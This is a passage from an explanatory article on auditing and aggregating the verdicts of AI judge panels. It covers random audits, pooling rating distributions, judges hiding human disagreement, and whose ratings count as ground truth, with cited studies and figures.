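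The rarer the errors, the larger the audit needs to be. If 9.1% of unanimous verdicts are wrong, a random sample of 30 has a 94% chance of including at least one error. If only 1% are wrong, the sample needs to be about 300 for a similar chance. Estimating the error rate precisely takes more checks than finding one error, because nine errors in a sample of 100 are compatible with a true rate from about 5% to 16%.

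Auditing unanimous verdicts leaves fewer reviews for split votes, but this can reduce the number of errors caught only slightly. With the error rates of Kohli's panel, 100 reviews of split votes would catch about 37 errors. If ten of those reviews went to unanimous verdicts instead, the total would fall to about 34.

The cost rule alone may not justify those ten reviews, but they are worth doing because they also provide information about the verdicts nobody checked. For example, Kohli's judges often reported contradictions where most people saw none. An operator who noticed this pattern in a handful of audited verdicts could change the prompt and rerun the panel on everything it had already judged.

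An operator can audit more heavily where errors are dangerous, for example checking 20% of approved changes to payment code and 1% of changes to help pages. The operator should still choose at random within each group and has to adjust for the different rates when estimating the panel's overall error. The auditor should give a verdict before seeing the panel's, because people tend to defer to an AI system that is usually right.

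A risk score can help direct further checks. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) found that, on items where at least 80% of the judges agreed, its score separated wrong verdicts from right ones better than competing methods on all five benchmarks, though the estimates were less certain on two. Such a score can't replace the random sample, because an operator has to check some of the verdicts it rates as safe to find out which errors it misses.

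## What if the question has no single right answer?

An audit can show that a verdict is wrong only if the question has a right answer, and some questions don't have one. Even when people know all the facts, those with different values may disagree about whether a law is just, and those with different tastes may disagree about whether a joke is funny. People may also read an ambiguous sentence in different ways.

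Suppose ten judges rate a joke from 1 to 5. Five give it 1 and five give it 5, so the mean is 3, the same as if all ten had given it 3. That might be a sensible estimate if the joke had a true score, but here it is an opinion that none of the judges holds.

### Averaging scores and averaging distributions

Averaging can preserve the split if each judge gives a probability for every possible score and the operator averages those probabilities score by score. The divided panel's result is then 50% on 1 and 50% on 5, while the unanimous panel's is 100% on 3. The operator can still calculate the mean from either distribution.

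The averaging theorem applies here too. The joke has no correct rating, but people do rate it, so an operator can score a judge's predicted distribution of ratings against individual people's ratings. A common choice for ordered scales is the ranked probability score, which is a proper scoring rule. For each point on the scale, it takes the predicted probability of a rating at or below that point, subtracts 1 if the person's rating was that low and 0 if not, and squares the result. The loss is the sum of these squares. If half of people give the joke 1 and half give it 5, a judge that puts all its probability on 3 has an average loss of 2, and a judge that predicts the even split has a loss of 1. This loss is convex, so the theorem covers the average of several judges' distributions.

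The pooled distribution doesn't show why the ratings are split. An even split between 1 and 5 could come from five judges choosing 1 and five choosing 5, from ten judges that each predict people will be divided, or from judges that are unsure of their own ratings. The prompt should therefore define what the probabilities mean, and the operator should store each judge's distribution as well as the average.

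Some ways of pooling distributions also weaken the split. *JudgeMoE* (October 2026) uses a weighted geometric mean. Suppose one judge puts 90% on a score of 1, 9% on 3 and 1% on 5, and a second judge does the reverse. The plain average puts 9% on 3. The geometric mean, with equal weights, puts about 32% on 3, because 1 and 5 each got only 1% from one of the judges. This may help when there is a true score to find, but when there isn't, it exaggerates the support for a compromise.

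*JudgeMoE* then turns the pooled distribution into a single expected score, so it doesn't predict how people's ratings will vary. Its results do show that rounding each judge's verdict too early loses information. When the method used only each judge's most likely score, its scores had an average correlation of 0.26 with human ratings. Adding each judge's expected score raised this to 0.37, and adding other summaries of the probabilities raised it to 0.38.

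In *Human-Residual Steering*, Lyu, Do and Pergola (2026) predict how people's ratings vary by training a small correction to an AI judge's internal activations. They kept the judge's own parameters fixed and trained the correction on individual people's ratings instead of their averages. Across 14 benchmarks, it reduced the distance between a small Qwen judge's distribution of ratings and people's from 0.565 to 0.352, on a measure that runs from 0 to about 0.83. A simpler method that adjusted only the judge's output probabilities reached 0.377, so most of the gain doesn't require access to the model's internals. The correction also improved predictions of people's average scores, raising the correlation with them from 0.449 to 0.579. The method needs training items that several people have rated.

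### Balanced answers and one-sided verdicts

Without such training, a judge may hide a disagreement before any averaging. Radharapu, Revel and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Arbiters of Ambivalence*, using questions with two defensible answers from ten datasets on topics such as moral dilemmas, social norms, personal taste, political controversies and ambiguous language. Where a dataset included people's answers, they generally kept only questions on which no answer had more than 70% support. For the other datasets, they relied on the topic being controversial or unsettled.

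They tested five models from 2024 or earlier in four roles. As an answerer, a model could agree, disagree or call the question debatable. As a pairwise judge, it compared a short argument for each side and could declare a tie. As a pointwise judge, it scored each argument separately from 0 to 10, and equal scores counted as neutral. In the debate role, it judged a three-round debate between two copies of itself. The table gives the share of neutral results, averaged over the ten datasets.

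| Model | Answerer | Pairwise judge | Pointwise judge | Judge after debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 61% | 6% | 61% | 8% |
| GPT-4o | 72% | 11% | 33% | 36% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 61% | 0% | 38% | 23% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 69% | 0% | 29% | 62% |
| Mistral 7B | 88% | 13% | 33% | 38% |

Every model took a side far more often when it compared two arguments than when it answered the question directly, so an operator can't assume that a chatbot known for balanced answers will be a balanced judge.

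The contrast comes partly from the prompts. The answerers were neutral so often because the prompt offered neutrality as an option. When Radharapu and colleagues removed that option, the share of neutral answers GPT-4o gave to questions with conflicting evidence online fell from 85% to 31%. A judge's preference for one argument also doesn't necessarily mean it has taken a side on the question, because it may have chosen that argument for its writing.

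The tie rate depended more on the judge than on the debaters. With Claude as the judge, 8% to 11% of debates ended in a tie, depending on the debaters, compared with 62% to 65% with Llama 3.1 8B as the judge. The researchers conclude that judges keep their initial stance, but the tie rates alone don't establish this, since a judge could declare just as many ties while changing which side it favoured.

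A tie isn't always the best verdict, either. If 70% of people favour one answer, a tie misstates their opinion. The benchmark also includes questions that presumably have a right answer nobody knows, such as whether parallel universes exist. It's better to give a probability for such questions than to declare both sides equally good.

Newer models can make the opposite error and decline to take a side. *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?* (2026) found that, for most models, the most common mismatch was choosing "hard to say" when the human annotator had taken a side. But those models were answering questions, not comparing arguments, so this doesn't show that newer judges are more neutral.

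### Do AI judges disagree where people do?

A panel could represent human disagreement even if each judge takes a side, provided its judges split in roughly the same proportions as people. In Kohli's panel of nine, the correlation between how divided the judges were and how divided people were was weak, at 0.30 on the MNLI language-inference items.

The panel also matched people's answers least well on the items that divided people most. Kohli measured the share of votes that would have to change for the two distributions to match, and found 19% on the least divisive third of items and 35% on the most divisive third. Some of that increase is due to chance, because nine votes are a small sample. On an evenly split question with two labels, the votes of nine randomly chosen people would differ from the even split by about 14% on average.

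Many of the panel's apparent errors were answers that a sizeable minority of people shared. No judge gave the most common human answer on 51 items, 36 of which were in the most divisive third. Across all 51, an average of 35% of people had chosen the panel's answer.

Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, found a closer match. They and 13 models classified 100 texts from each of 14 political science studies, for example by whether a text was about gun control. They measured disagreement among the models on a scale from 0 (all agree) to 0.5 (an even split). In the seven studies where the human coders agreed most, the models' disagreement averaged 0.075 on texts that the three coders labelled unanimously and 0.250 on texts that divided them. The results for the other seven studies were similar.

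The two findings are compatible because a panel can split more often on texts that divide people without splitting in the same proportions as people do. An 11–2 vote among 13 models scores 0.26, which is enough to suggest that a text is contentious, but an operator can learn little from it about how many people hold each view.

Li and colleagues compared the votes of 32 AI judges with human ratings of 1,000 online comments, each rated for toxicity by at least 50 people. The AI votes matched the human split about as well as the votes of 1.5 randomly chosen people would. Asking two people about each comment would therefore have given a better estimate of that split, on average, than asking all 32 models.

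Even accurate judges can hide disagreement among people. Suppose 60% of people find a comment toxic. If each of 32 judges correctly predicts the majority view, the panel votes 32–0, and the vote doesn't show that the other 40% disagree. Each judge also matches the majority label every time, while a randomly chosen person matches it only 60% of the time. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) reports that when human raters disagree, comparing AI judges with the raters' pooled labels often makes the judges seem to match or surpass people.

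The split on an AI panel also depends on which models the operator chose. If five judges approve of a policy and five disapprove, adding five models similar to the first group changes the vote to 10–5, even though the original verdicts are the same. Disagreement among AI judges is therefore not a sample of human opinion. An operator who wants to know what people think has to ask them, or use a judge trained and tested on their individual ratings.

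A panel may also agree because its members generate the same few possibilities. In *On Epistemic Diversity in Large Language Models*, Kirsten, Krämer and Zafar (2026) define epistemic diversity as the range of valid answers, explanations and ways of reasoning that a model offers. When they repeatedly asked leading models to prove that there are infinitely many primes, the models gave only Euclid's proof, although mathematicians know at least 200. Explicitly asking for alternatives helped. In a separate test, models had to name well-known members of a profession, and they gave many more valid names when asked for several at once or for more in later turns.

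Kirsten and colleagues didn't study AI judges, but a judge that knows only the standard approach might mark down an unfamiliar one that works just as well. An operator could ask each judge to list other acceptable answers before scoring. The researchers add that more variety isn't always better, and that for questions about values, which groups of people the answers represent may matter more.

### Whose opinion should the score reflect?

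Before preserving a disagreement, an operator should check whether unclear wording in the question caused it. Nakamura and colleagues added clearer definitions and rules for mixed cases to the instructions for one of their tasks. Agreement among the human coders rose from about 0.27 to 0.64, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Most of the recent models also agreed more with people, though two of the weaker ones did worse with the longer instructions. Better wording can resolve disagreements over definitions, such as what counts as gun control, but people will still differ on matters of taste, such as whether a joke is funny.

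When a real difference of values or taste remains, some uses still require a single number. To rank models or reward an answer, an operator must decide which distributions of ratings are better than others. The joke that half the judges love and half hate has the same mean rating as one that everybody rates 3. An operator who wants to delight as many people as possible should choose the divisive joke, and one who wants to avoid offending anyone should choose the other. The ratings don't show which aim is better, and escalating the choice to a reviewer only makes it depend on the reviewer's values.

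Keeping the distribution leaves that decision open and lets other people see what a given rule would ignore. The result still isn't neutral, because somebody chose whose ratings to collect. *Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) examined a dataset in which two crowd workers and two screened experts compared the same pairs of AI answers. On the 2,885 items where the two crowd workers agreed with each other and so did the two experts, the two groups picked opposite winners 9.2% of the time.

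The six models in the dataset ranked in the same order whichever group's labels Jha used. This was partly luck, since switching groups had a 28% chance of moving at least one model. For ten models spread evenly over the same range of scores, the chance would be 86%. The choice of raters affects training more than it affects a short ranking, because the model learns from individual comparisons, where the differences between groups don't cancel out.

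All three AI judges that Jha tested agreed more often with the crowd workers than with the experts, by between 3.7 and 6.9 percentage points. A developer who reports that a judge "agrees with people" should therefore say which people. To let others check how the choice of people affects the result, the developer also has to keep each person's rating and group, because neither can be recovered from an average.

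When the purpose is measurement, the operator may be able to report a range instead of choosing one answer. Nakamura and colleagues suggest counting ambiguous items first as "no" and then as "yes". If 60 of 100 comments are clearly toxic, 25 clearly aren't and 15 could reasonably go either way, the toxic share is between 60% and 75%. They use disagreement among AI models to estimate which items are ambiguous, then correct the estimate with a random sample that people have checked. If most items are ambiguous, the range will be too wide to be much use.
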